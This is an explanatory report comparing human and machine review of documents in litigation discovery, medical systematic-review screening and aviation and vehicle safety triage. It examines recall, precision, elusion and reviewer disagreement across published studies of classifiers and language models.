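# Human-in-the-loop versus full automation of expert document review

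## Expert document review and the degrees of automation

In expert document review, people who know a subject read a large collection of documents and decide what each one is or what should happen to it. Lawyers do this before handing evidence to an opponent, medical researchers when gathering studies on a treatment, and safety agencies when handling reports from pilots and drivers. Usually only a small part of the collection matters, so organisations have looked for decades for software that could take over some of the sorting. Language models, which can work from a written description of what to look for, now do much of it. An analyst (the expert who reads and decides) does several different tasks, and software can take them over one at a time. This makes it hard to give a single answer to whether review still needs an analyst when missing or misjudging a document would have serious consequences.

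### What analysts do

In litigation, each side can ask the other for documents that bear on the dispute. A lawyer for the party that holds them decides whether each document is responsive, meaning it meets the criteria in the request, and whether it is privileged, meaning the client may lawfully withhold it. According to *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020), the producing party typically wants to review everything it hands over so that it can label confidential material, keep back what it need not give, and understand its own case. A lawyer who receives only the finished labels misses the facts they would have learned by reading the documents.

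A systematic review gathers all the studies that meet stated criteria on a question and combines their findings. Researchers search databases, screen titles and abstracts, and then read the full text of the studies that remain. In *Selecting studies to include in the review*, the health-evidence organisation Cochrane requires at least two people to judge each study's eligibility independently, and requires the team to decide in advance how to settle disagreements. For screening titles and abstracts, however, a second reader is desirable but not required. Reviewers assess the most records at this stage, and a study that a single reader rejects by mistake never reaches the full-text stage, where two readers are required.

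At the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), safety analysts screen voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. The system received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and decide how much further attention it gets and how soon. If a report describes a hazard, they can send an alert to whoever has the authority to fix it. These analysts have at least ten years of experience in their field (NASA, 2021). The usual intake has since grown to more than 10,000 reports a month, and a safety analyst still screens every one, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

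A similar daily volume of reports can get far less attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, says that technical experts review each complaint it receives from vehicle owners. However, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), a report by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that one employee did the initial screening of roughly 330 complaints a day. That employee spent about half the day on other work, decided each complaint within seconds and set some 90% aside. A person looked at every report at both agencies, but the amount of reading this involved was very different.

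Researchers have measured machine review mainly in litigation and in literature screening. Claims about safety triage lean more on analogy.

### The parts of the job

Someone has to set the criteria before anyone reads the documents. In litigation, the request supplies a first version, which the lawyers then interpret. In aviation, NASA (2017) describes a list of "Bold Items", drawn up jointly with the Federal Aviation Administration, of the kinds of incident that experts always code in full, including near mid-air collisions and loss of aircraft control. NHTSA's initial screener had no formal guidance, so he worked from experience and precedent and gave low priority to engine, transmission and body complaints. Others could hardly test this rule because nobody had written it down.

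Decisions on single documents come next, and they take most of the hours. *AI and the evolution of document review and production* (McQuillen and McCann, 2026) puts human review at 40 to 70 documents an hour. Mistakes can be as mundane as a wrong code. In 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had cut out three times when a knee hit the keys, and NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under a code for headlight switches. The fault was an ignition switch that could slip out of position, shut off the engine and disable the air bags. General Motors did not begin the recall until 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

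Borderline cases need a separate procedure. The Cochrane Handbook, as quoted by Queen's University Library, describes inclusion decisions as among the most influential in a review and says they involve judgement. JBI, which publishes a methods manual for evidence reviews, has reviewers settle disagreements by consensus or refer them to a third person. In litigation, McQuillen and McCann would reserve senior lawyers for privilege and edge cases. Borderline cases arise only partly from carelessness. Grossman and Cormack point out that equally knowledgeable reviewers disagree about many documents no matter how clear the criteria are. Disagreement between two independent readers shows that a document is borderline, but a single machine label doesn't show this unless the software also gives a usable measure of its uncertainty.

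Somebody also has to check the quality of the decisions. The aviation system runs a final check on every report that gets full analysis. The division head at NHTSA described his oversight of the initial screener as "minimal".

Someone has to answer for the result of a review, including why a document was rejected. Cochrane requires at least one explicit reason for excluding any study that a reader might reasonably expect to find in the review. When the Inspector General's auditors examined NHTSA complaints from the last quarter of 2013, they found no justification recorded on about 57% of those that the more senior screeners had decided not to pursue. Unexplained rejections existed before machine review, which can multiply them.

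### From manual review to prompted models

Until the 1990s lawyers reviewed mostly paper. As electronic files multiplied, they turned to keyword culling: reviewers read the documents that matched a list of search terms and presumed the rest irrelevant. A 1985 study by Blair and Maron, which Grossman and Cormack recount, had already contradicted that presumption. Lawyers and paralegals searched the files on a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. From 2006 to 2011 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared search methods. A few, including a classifier trained on human decisions, did very well, while most competing products did not. Lawyers came to call these methods "technology-assisted review", and a US court first approved their use in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. In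 *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), the judge who wrote that opinion, treats prompted language models as the next generation of the same technology. He reports that in July 2026, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal court allowed a review in which such a model made the final responsiveness decisions and people checked samples.

A trained classifier learns from documents that reviewers have already labelled. Software breaks each document into features such as words and phrases, and an algorithm, often logistic regression, estimates how strongly each feature points to relevance. It then ranks the unread documents by their probability of being relevant. In continuous active learning, the standard method in litigation, reviewers label documents near the top of the ranking, the algorithm updates on those labels, and the cycle repeats until the top of the ranking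 yields almost no new relevant documents. The initial batch alone is often 500 to 1,000 documents, according to McQuillen and McCann. A prompted model needs no labelled examples. McQuillen and McCann describe its input as a set of simple questions with background on the people and events, worded so that the client's allegations are not presented as facts. These instructions may be the only way the analyst's knowledge enters the software, whereas a classifier draws on hundreds of decisions about real documents.

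### Measuring a review

Grossman and Cormack (2013) compiled *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review* to clarify the muddled vocabulary for scoring reviews.

Suppose a collection holds 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant. Its prevalence, the share of documents that are relevant, is 1% (lawyers often call this "richness"). Suppose also that the machine has 95% recall, or sensitivity, meaning it finds 95% of the relevant documents, and 95% specificity, meaning it correctly rejects 95% of the irrelevant ones.

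| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine marks relevant | 950 | 4,950 | 5,900 |
| Machine rejects | 50 | 94,050 | 94,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of documents marked relevant that are relevant, here 950 out of 5,900, or about 16%. The 94,100 rejected documents form the discard pile if no one will read them. Elusion is the share of the discard pile that is relevant, here 50 out of 94,100, or about 0.05%.

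Real productions have had precision almost that low. Grossman and Cormack cite an airline antitrust case in which one defendant's production had 97% recall and 17% precision. Only about 600,000 of the 3.5 million documents the defendant handed over were responsive.

The low precision comes mostly from the low prevalence. If the collection had 10,000 relevant documents, the same machine would find 9,500 and wrongly pass 4,500, so precision would jump to about 68%. Misses would rise to 500 and elusion to about 0.6%. A precision or elusion figure from one collection is therefore of little use for predicting results on another unless prevalence is reported with it.

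The machine in the original example is 95% accurate, since it decides 95,000 of the 100,000 documents correctly, but 94,050 of those decisions are rejections of irrelevant documents, which are plentiful and mostly easy to get right. If recall fell to 50%, the machine would miss 500 relevant documents instead of 50, but its accuracy would fall only from 95% to about 94.6%. A program that rejected every document would be 99% accurate while missing all 1,000 relevant documents.

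The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If analysts read what the machine marks relevant, they spend roughly 70 to 125 hours on the 4,950 false alarms, at the pace McQuillen and McCann give, and correct those errors as they read. The 50 misses add no reading time, but they stay in the discard pile, where they look like the other 94,050 documents. They may be near-copies of documents already found, or they may include the one letter that decides the case. Grossman and Cormack therefore judge a review by the novelty and importance of what it missed as well as by the number of misses.

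All these figures assume that someone knows which 1,000 documents are relevant. In practice, evaluators score results against a reviewer's decisions, which they treat as correct. Grossman and Cormack call the infallibility of such a reference standard a "convenient fiction".

### What "removing the analyst" means

There are at least six arrangements between a fully manual review and one with no expert reader. The table shows each applied to the same 100,000 documents. "Selected documents" are those the machine marks relevant, and the audit is assumed to draw 2,000 decisions at random from the whole collection.

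| Arrangement | Documents experts read | What the analyst gives up | The 50 documents the machine would reject wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual reading | 100,000 | Nothing | No machine has rejected them |
| Machine ranking with full reading | 100,000 | Choosing the order | An expert reads them, probably late |
| Expert confirmation of every machine decision | 100,000 | Making the first judgement | An expert sees each one with a proposed rejection |
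| Expert reading of selected documents | 5,900 | Reading the discard pile | The rejections stand |
| Sample audit | 2,000 | Deciding most single documents | The sample catches about one |
| Full automation | 0 | All reading | The rejections stand, with no expert check |

Manual reading of the example collection would take roughly 1,400 to 2,500 hours. Ranking saves none of that time if analysts read every document, but it brings urgent documents forward, which may be the whole benefit for a safety agency. Users of continuous active learning stop early, typically once estimated recall reaches 80 to 85%, and McQuillen and McCann put the saving at 20 to 40% of the documents. Stopping early turns the same software from a ranking tool into a rejection tool, because the remaining documents go unread.

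In the strict form of human-in-the-loop review, a person must make or confirm each decision before it takes effect. An analyst who confirms every decision can veto any of them but no longer forms a view from scratch. How useful the veto is depends on whether the analyst would notice a wrong label, and the time available for each document limits that.

According to Grossman and Cormack, the most common use of technology-assisted review in litigation is to have lawyers read only the documents the machine marks relevant. In the example, lawyers read 5,900 documents, and the machine's decision on the other 94,100 is final, subject to a later validation check. The common description of this method as human review with machine help therefore fits only the documents that reach a lawyer. Human reading cannot raise recall here either, and usually lowers it, because readers also reject some relevant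 documents. If the lawyers recognised 85% of the 950 relevant documents they read, they would keep about 808, and recall for the whole process would be 81%. The reading does improve precision and protect against handing over privileged material.

Analysts can also choose to read the documents about which the software is least certain, or every document that might be privileged. For the first screening of search results, Cochrane's Screen4Me service reuses earlier assessments of the same records, applies a classifier that separates randomised trials from other records, and can pass records to a crowd of volunteers (Cochrane, 2021). Some of the experts' work can therefore go to other people instead of software.

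In a sample audit, experts check a random sample of machine decisions and the rest take effect unread. The analyst no longer decides what happens to most documents, but judges whether the process is good enough. In the example, a sample of 2,000 decisions is expected to contain only one miss, so an audit can estimate errors but is a very poor way to fix them one by one. Human teams also check each other this way. Booth's options for study selection include one reader plus a check of a random sample of 10% or 20%. In litigation, Grossman and Cormack link production without individual review to cost-sensitive parties, collections that hold few privileged documents, and the large document demands that US antitrust authorities make during merger investigations.

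Under full automation, the machine's decisions take effect without an expert reading any of the documents, not even a sample. Someone still has to write the criteria, and someone is still accountable when a relevant document is found among the discards. The litigation workflows that Grossman and Cormack recommend are not fully automated, because reviewers validate the result afterwards even when nobody reads the documents before production.

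## How accurate machine review is compared with expert review

Since 2011, it has looked doubtful that the people who do most of the reading in large document reviews are more accurate than software, and newer studies mostly add to the doubt. Arguments for keeping an analyst in document review often rest on experts being more accurate, which the studies hardly test. The human reviewers they compare with software are mostly law students, contract lawyers and graduate researchers, while more senior people usually supply the decisions that count as correct.

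### The challenge to reading everything

Lawyers traditionally treated having people read every document as the standard that any shortcut had to match. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, challenged that view with data from the 2009 round of search comparisons at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The collection held 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Lawyers wrote a mock complaint and seven requests for documents. For each request, a senior lawyer explained what counted as relevant and ruled on disputed documents.

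Grossman and Cormack analysed two of the eleven participating teams, the review company H5 and the University of Waterloo, which handled five requests between them. H5 wrote large numbers of narrow search queries, each meant to find a few relevant documents and little else. Waterloo's team searched and labelled documents by hand, trained a classifier on the labels, and then reviewed documents in the order the classifier ranked them, spending about three seconds on each. The two teams read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection per request. The comparison group consisted of law students and of lawyers from document-review companies. They had labelled a sample from the same collection, which Grossman and Cormack used to estimate how the group would have scored if it had read everything.

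| Request | Manual reviewers | Recall, with software | Recall, manual | Precision, with software | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Law students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| 202 | Law students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| 203 | Professional reviewers | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| 204 | Professional reviewers | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| 207 | Professional reviewers | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
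| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The average difference in recall is not statistically significant. It comes entirely from requests 203 and 204, where the professional reviewers had very low recall. On the other three requests, their recall was slightly higher on average than that of the teams using software, although it was slightly lower on request 201. The average difference in precision is much larger than chance would explain. A team using software could therefore find about as many of the relevant documents as exhaustive manual review, and produce a set with a much smaller share of irrelevant ones, after reading about 2% of the documents.

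Grossman and Cormack chose the two teams they thought most likely to improve on manual review, and Cormack belonged to one of them. Other features of the design favoured manual review. The students and contract lawyers worked from more detailed guidelines, and their sample held a higher share of relevant documents than the full collection, which probably made the relevant ones easier to notice. A person at Waterloo read every document the team submitted, so its results support using software to choose what people read, but they are much weaker evidence for submitting the software's selections unread.

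Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers had rejected on two of the requests. By their count, 65% of the rejections were plain errors. For example, on a request about the destruction of documents, a reviewer rejected an email whose writer planned to be shredding until 11 in the morning. Another 31% came from misreading the definition of relevance, and only 4% were debatable. Expert knowledge would help with the misread definitions. It would probably help less with the plain errors, because their likely causes include fatigue, inattention and data-entry mistakes, and specialists who read hundreds of emails a day get tired too.

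### Prompted models in litigation

The teams of 2009 relied on thousands of human decisions about the documents themselves, so their results don't carry over automatically to prompted models.

The Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026) includes a test by Robert Keeling and three colleagues at Redgrave, a US law firm that specialises in electronic evidence. They used a closed matter in which their client had answered a regulator's subpoena. The software was Relativity's aiR for Review, which then ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Keeling's team wrote a prompt from the original reviewers' instructions, then revised it using two batches of 50 documents because the tool gave too much weight to certain industry terms. The main test used 1,600 documents, mostly emails and attachments. The two lawyers who had led the original review split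 these between them and coded each one afresh, and their decisions became the reference standard.

| Label from the tool | Documents | Relevant, according to the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error, no label | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

If only the documents in the first row go forward, recall is 83.9% and precision is 84.7%. Adding the borderline documents raises recall to 96.2% but lowers precision to 58.4%. With the first row alone, the tool missed 90 relevant documents, but it had firmly rejected only 12 of them. Most of the others were in the borderline group, and a person would have found them by reading that group's 368 documents.

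A pre-publication excerpt of *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, reported 89% recall and 85% precision but was marked as subject to revision. The published figures replace these, and a change in the reference standard may explain the drop. In the final version, senior lawyers coded every document, but the results table still has an unused row for documents "identified in conflict review". The row is perhaps left over from an earlier count based on rechecking only the documents on which the tool and the original reviewers disagreed. Such a count misses relevant documents that both the tool and the reviewers rejected, which makes recall look higher.

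According to the article, the tool found relevant documents about as well as the original lawyers did, with fewer false alarms. However, the results table gives scores only for the tool, so readers cannot check how large the difference was. The test conditions were also fairly favorable to software. About 35% of the sampled documents were relevant, and the team had already excluded about 6% of the documents because they had too little text for the tool, too much, or none. The tool read only extracted text, so it could not use metadata or the link between an email and its attachment, both of which a lawyer would normally have.

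Results were more mixed for sorting documents by legal issue. The tool and the original reviewers disagreed about at least one of ten issue tags on 380 of the 1,600 documents. The senior lawyers sided wholly with the tool on 167 of these, wholly with the reviewers on 126, and partly with each on 87. The tool therefore had at least one wrong tag on 213 documents and the reviewers on 254, not counting errors that both made. Accuracy varied a good deal by issue, so a lawyer who relied on the tags to prepare one argument could do much better or worse than the overall figures suggest.

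Redgrave LLP also compared aiR for Review with a 24-person team that used active learning, on roughly 45,000 documents from a public data set. The request concerned drug marketing and controlled substances. A document was relevant only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal requirements, so a mention of opioid sales was not enough. A subject-matter expert then coded a random sample without seeing the tool's output.

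| | aiR for Review | Team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of human work | about 18 | about 1,123 |

These rounded figures imply that about 7% of the collection, or some 3,000 documents, was relevant. On that estimate, the tool found about 750 more relevant documents than the team and marked about 4,400 more documents in all. The 18 hours don't seem to include reading the documents the tool marked, which would take another 140 to 240 hours at the pace McQuillen and McCann give for human review. The saving would still be very large. According to Keeling's summary, the tool also left fewer important documents behind, but the figures can't show this because recall and elusion count every relevant document equally.

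Both tests evaluated the same vendor's product. Relativity distributes the comparison with active learning as *Putting Gen AI to the Test* and calls it independent. Redgrave is a separate company, but its lawyers use similar tools in their client work. Keeling and Ray Mangum worked on the test of 1,600 documents and also wrote, with two others, *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*, an article on the comparison with active learning. The two results agree, but because the tests share a product and some authors, another group would need to repeat them before they could count as separate confirmation. Keeling warns against treating the comparison as a benchmark for every matter.

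### Screening for medical reviews

One of the most favourable results for machine screening in systematic reviews comes from otto-SR, a workflow that uses language models to screen studies and extract their data. The preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares it with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five reviews. The reference standard was the original review teams' decisions after reading the full texts. otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant records, and the researchers found 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant records, so otto-SR's higher recall did not come from accepting many more of them.

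The same team used otto-SR to rerun the 12 reviews in one Cochrane issue, which covered 146,276 records, and two people examined every discrepancy. The software wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, but the rerun also updated the reviews, so some of the extra 50 may be newer. After people verified the screening and the extracted data, the pooled result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Few accuracy studies test whether errors change a review's conclusions, but this part of the evidence applies to software whose work was checked by two people.

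Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, tested six models on 23 Cochrane reviews. The newest were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. On a balanced set of 800 abstracts, the highest recall was 100% for any model and 77.5% for any human researcher. The highest precision was 92.7% for the models and 91.1% for the researchers. These are the best scores on each measure, so the model with perfect recall may not be the one with the best precision. The team then tested the strongest combinations of model and prompt on 119,695 records from repeated database searches. Recall ranged from 75.6% to 100%, so a combination that did well in development could still miss nearly a quarter of the relevant records.

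Some teams got worse results from the start. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026) ran two of Meta's open-weight models on local machines and compared their decisions with human ones on 150 records, of which 80 were relevant. Llama 3.3, from 2024, missed 26 of the 80 (67.5% recall), and Llama 4 Scout, from 2025, missed 16 (80% recall). It is unclear why about 53% of the sampled records were relevant when the full screening passed only 390 of 1,888 records, or 21%. The sample may have differed from the rest of the collection. If it didn't, the full screening, including the people who settled disagreements between the models, missed far more relevant records than the check suggests.

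Recall can be low even when the model misses no study that belongs in the review. Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, used GPT-4o to screen records for a living systematic review, one updated as new studies appear, of drugs that act on dopamine as a treatment for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. Measured against the records that people had passed on for full reading, recall was 91% in the original search, 100% in the first update and 58% in the second. The second update had only 12 such records. GPT-4o rejected five of them, and the human reviewers excluded the same five after reading the full texts. Measured against the studies included in the review, recall was 100% each time, although only three of those 63 studies came from the updates.

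The same defence fails for some newer models. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* (Shin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a review that compared two ways of giving antibiotics during joint replacement. People had screened 165 abstracts, passed 26 on for full reading and kept 15 studies. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5 found 90.4% of the 26, GPT-5 Pro 57.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46.1%. Gemini therefore passed about 12 of the 26, so it must have missed at least three of the 15 included studies on average, even if its other misses were harmless. Accuracy, the paper's headline measure, hides these misses. GPT-5 Pro had the highest accuracy of the three at this stage, 92.4%, but missed more than 40% of the 26 records.

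### Why the results vary

Much of the spread seems to depend on how the software handles doubtful records. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) told the model to keep a record unless the abstract clearly failed one of the criteria. If an abstract left something out, the model was to assume that the full text might supply it. The team revised the prompts to aim for 100% recall, regardless of precision. Across five reviews, Llama 3.1 then found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about the same. By contrast, GPT-5 Pro in Shin and colleagues' test rejected 99% of the irrelevant abstracts but also many of the relevant ones. Recall can therefore differ widely between studies because of the researchers' instructions or the models' own tendencies, which makes it hard to interpret without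 precision or specificity.

The studies also differ in how much effort went into the prompts. Looareesuwan and colleagues used five example records per review. Homiar and colleagues used 1,045 records over three months, and their estimate that GPT-4o would cut screening by 65% to 86% leaves out that time. This effort can be worthwhile in a living review, where the same prompts serve every update, but for a single search that returns 165 abstracts, reading them would be quicker.

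Some of the variation comes from the models. Looareesuwan and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5, released in 2024, the same records and the same style of prompt as the other two models, and its recall was only 77% to 89%. It also saved the most work, so it was probably stricter as well as less accurate. A later release date does not guarantee better recall. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, did worse at the abstract stage than GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 had done on other reviews, though the collections were too different to rank the models. Results from the same model can also vary between runs. GPT-5 rejected 103 of 165 abstracts in one run and 126 of the same abstracts in another run three weeks later.

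Published tests also lag behind the models available. The three models that Shin and colleagues tested in October and November 2025 are the newest that any of these studies names. Looareesuwan and colleagues' paper, published in August 2026, covers models from 2024 and early 2025. Keeling's summary of the comparison with active learning doesn't name the model behind aiR for Review, and the abstract on otto-SR doesn't name its models either. Newer models may well do better, but a team that adopts one can't take its error rate from these papers.

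Prevalence accounts for most of the drop in precision when a study moves from a test set to a real search. In Sanghera and colleagues' balanced set, the best precision was above 90%. In the full search results, it was between 0.4% and 9.6%, so reviewers would have had to read about 10 to 250 records marked as relevant to find one relevant study. Lower prevalence does not by itself reduce recall. But when relevant records are rare, each one has a large effect on measured recall, and in Shin and colleagues' test a single abstract changed it by almost four points.

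The criteria also affect accuracy, but their effect is harder to predict. In *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening*, Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on six reviews with a common prompt design. Its performance varied greatly between them. Its average recall matched the 86% that earlier research had reported for a single human reader, but it let through more irrelevant records than such a reader would. Naïve Bayes, an older and simpler type of classifier, had even higher recall, but someone first had to label 70% of each collection to train it.

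In a practitioner's test described in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, Tara Emory found that a language model generally performed well on issues that called for a nuanced reading of the content. It was weaker on issues with several conditions, such as a named company together with a certain topic, and on issues that depended on a date. A paralegal would find a date rule easy, so how hard a document is for people is a poor guide to whether software will get it wrong.

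### Who the human reviewers were

Redgrave's comparison with active learning used a 24-person team for the first pass and an expert's decisions as the reference standard. In 2009, students and contract lawyers supplied the first labels, and a senior lawyer could overrule them on appeal. In the otto-SR study, graduate researchers were scored against decisions that the original review teams had made with access to the full texts. An expert whose own decisions are the reference standard scores 100% by definition, so none of these designs could have shown software beating the expert.

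How much this weakens the case for software depends on who would otherwise read the documents. A company choosing between aiR for Review and a team of contract reviewers has roughly the comparison it needs, since senior lawyers would not have read all 45,000 documents anyway. So does a research group that would otherwise give its abstracts to graduate students. For the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a comparison with law students is little help in estimating what its veteran analysts would miss.

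The accuracy of human review depends on the number of reviewers as well as their experience. Aigner and colleagues used a single reader, with a recall of 86%, as their benchmark. Careful medical reviews often have two people screen each abstract independently. If each missed a random 14% of the relevant records, and one vote were enough to keep a record, both would miss only about 2% of them. The real gain is smaller, because a badly written abstract can mislead both readers. Software that matches one reader may still be less accurate than the two-reader process it would replace, although that process requires twice as much reading.

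There is limited evidence of experts making mistakes. After his blind coding, Redgrave's expert went back to 151 documents that he had rejected and the tool had marked relevant. This time he could see the tool's reasons, and he decided that 10 of the documents were relevant after all. He stood by his rejection of the other 141. The exercise can't settle whether the expert or the tool was more accurate, because he was judging his own work after seeing the tool's reasons. A fair test would need at least one expert to review documents on the same terms as the tool, and other experts who had seen neither set of answers to decide what was correct.

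## How to measure what the machine missed

To validate a machine review, a team has to estimate how many relevant documents the machine rejected. Someone has to decide which documents are relevant, and experts often disagree about that. The team then has to find the relevant documents among the rejected ones, where they may be rarer than one in a thousand. A team that does either step badly can still report high recall.

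### Whose labels count

Redgrave's comparison of aiR for Review with a 24-person team shows how much a result can depend on whose decisions count as correct. Measured against one expert's decisions, the tool had 88% recall and the team, which used active learning, had 64%. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. They found that the team's contract lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and that the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers had accepted. The tool's selections were counted without review by the lawyers, but the team's total included only documents that the lawyers accepted, so the team's recall could not go much above 64% however well the software ranked the documents.

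When Cormack and Grossman applied the lawyers' decisions to both sets, recall was 64% for active learning and 59.5% for aiR. When they ignored those decisions and counted everything each system had selected, recall was 97.2% for active learning and 88% for aiR. The 97.2% is less impressive because active learning had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. Cormack and Grossman also have a stake in the argument, since they developed the active learning methods they recommend over aiR. Even so, much of the original 24-point gap arose because the expert and the contract lawyers disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence about the software.

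Researchers often measure such disagreement by overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers mark relevant divided by the number that at least one marks relevant. Two reviewers who each mark 100 documents and agree on 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. In the Redgrave data, the expert's overlap was 0.32 with the contract lawyers and 0.42 with aiR's stricter labels. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman collected, the overlap between different professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. When an archivist labelled the same records twice, the overlap between his two sets of labels was only 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the question.

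In 2000 the information retrieval researcher Ellen Voorhees concluded that human agreement sets a practical ceiling of about 65% precision at 65% recall. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) gives almost the same figures for student assessors. A machine can exceed 65% recall by accepting more documents, as aiR did at 29% precision. The ceiling isn't fixed, since Keeling's team reached about 84% on both precision and recall in its test of 1,600 documents. The team's prompt came from the original review's instructions, and the lawyers who had led that review supplied the labels, which may have helped.

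Careful rereading can resolve some disagreements but not all. In *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) studied about 3,000 appeals against first-pass decisions in the 2009 search comparison. Senior lawyers upheld 89% of the appeals. Grossman and Cormack reviewed a sample of the overturned decisions and judged nearly 90% to be clear errors by the first reader. For example, one reader had rejected a message asking a colleague to pay $80 for fantasy football, although the request was for documents about fantasy football. About 5% were arguable, such as an email on where to store original guarantees, for a request about keeping or destroying documents. In the remaining 5% or so, they thought the senior lawyer was wrong. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one request, and she relabelled ten of her own rulings that Cormack doubted, without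 seeing her earlier decisions. She repeated five, reversed three and called two arguable. These documents were unusually hard, so her general error rate was probably much lower.

Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, compared single reviewers' decisions with the final lists of included studies in 25 medical reviews and found an error rate of 10.76%. Most of these errors must be abstracts that a reviewer accepted but that were excluded after full-text review. The final lists held only about 5.5% of the records, and at least one of two reviewers had accepted each of those, so wrong rejections can account for at most about 2.7 of the 10.76 percentage points. A study that both reviewers rejected could not reach the final list, so it was never counted as an error, even if it belonged there.

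Imperfect labels are less of a problem when the aim is only to rank methods. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) cites early studies in which disagreement had only minor effects on comparisons between search engines. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, likewise relied on independent assessment of a properly designed random sample, without assuming that the assessors were infallible. The Redgrave comparison went wrong because only one of the two methods included the contract lawyers' decisions. It is harder for a team to tell whether its own review found 90% of the relevant documents, because the answer depends directly on how strict the expert is.

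### What lies behind an apparent machine error

*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examines why models and researchers disagree. People and models separately screened just over 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews. The main models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, two inexpensive models from 2025, which were given the review's criteria but no examples. The team then sorted 108 disagreements by cause.

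| Cause | Disagreements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model inferred the wrong topic | 36 | Models accepted studies of how to test AI, when the review wanted AI used for testing |
| Topic present but not central | 23 | A model accepted papers that cite time pressure only as motivation |
| Unclear boundary of a term | 19 | A model placed Volvo Trucks outside the software industry |
| Information missing from the abstract | 13 | A model rejected a paper on effort estimation because its abstract did not mention expert judgement |
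| Model gave a keyword too much weight | 8 | A model accepted a diabetes study because it mentioned open-source software |
| Human error | 5 | Two researchers overlooked a paper on time pressure and improvisation in a software team |
| Criteria combined wrongly | 4 | A model required two criteria when either one was enough |

About 62% of the disagreements have one of the three causes that are most clearly the model's fault. Another 30% come from vague terms or abstracts with too little detail, where a different expert might have agreed with the model. The errors in combining criteria were partly the team's fault, because the original instructions did not properly explain how to combine them. The team fixed this by having the model judge each criterion separately and combining the answers with ordinary code.

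Only five cases count as human error, and one of those is doubtful, whereas Grossman and Cormack blamed human error for nearly all the overturned decisions in their study. Human screening was stronger here, since in most of the six reviews at least two researchers had screened the papers and settled their differences. The definition was also narrow, because a case counted as human error only if the researchers changed their minds after reading the model's reasons. This meant that the people who judged the disagreements were often reviewing their own decisions.

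Other teams have found that human doubt and machine error only partly overlap. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, a commercial platform disagreed with the human decision on 29 of 160 abstracts. The human reviewers had disagreed with each other on six of those 29 (21%), compared with 14% of all the abstracts. Most of the platform's errors were on abstracts that the reviewers had agreed on.

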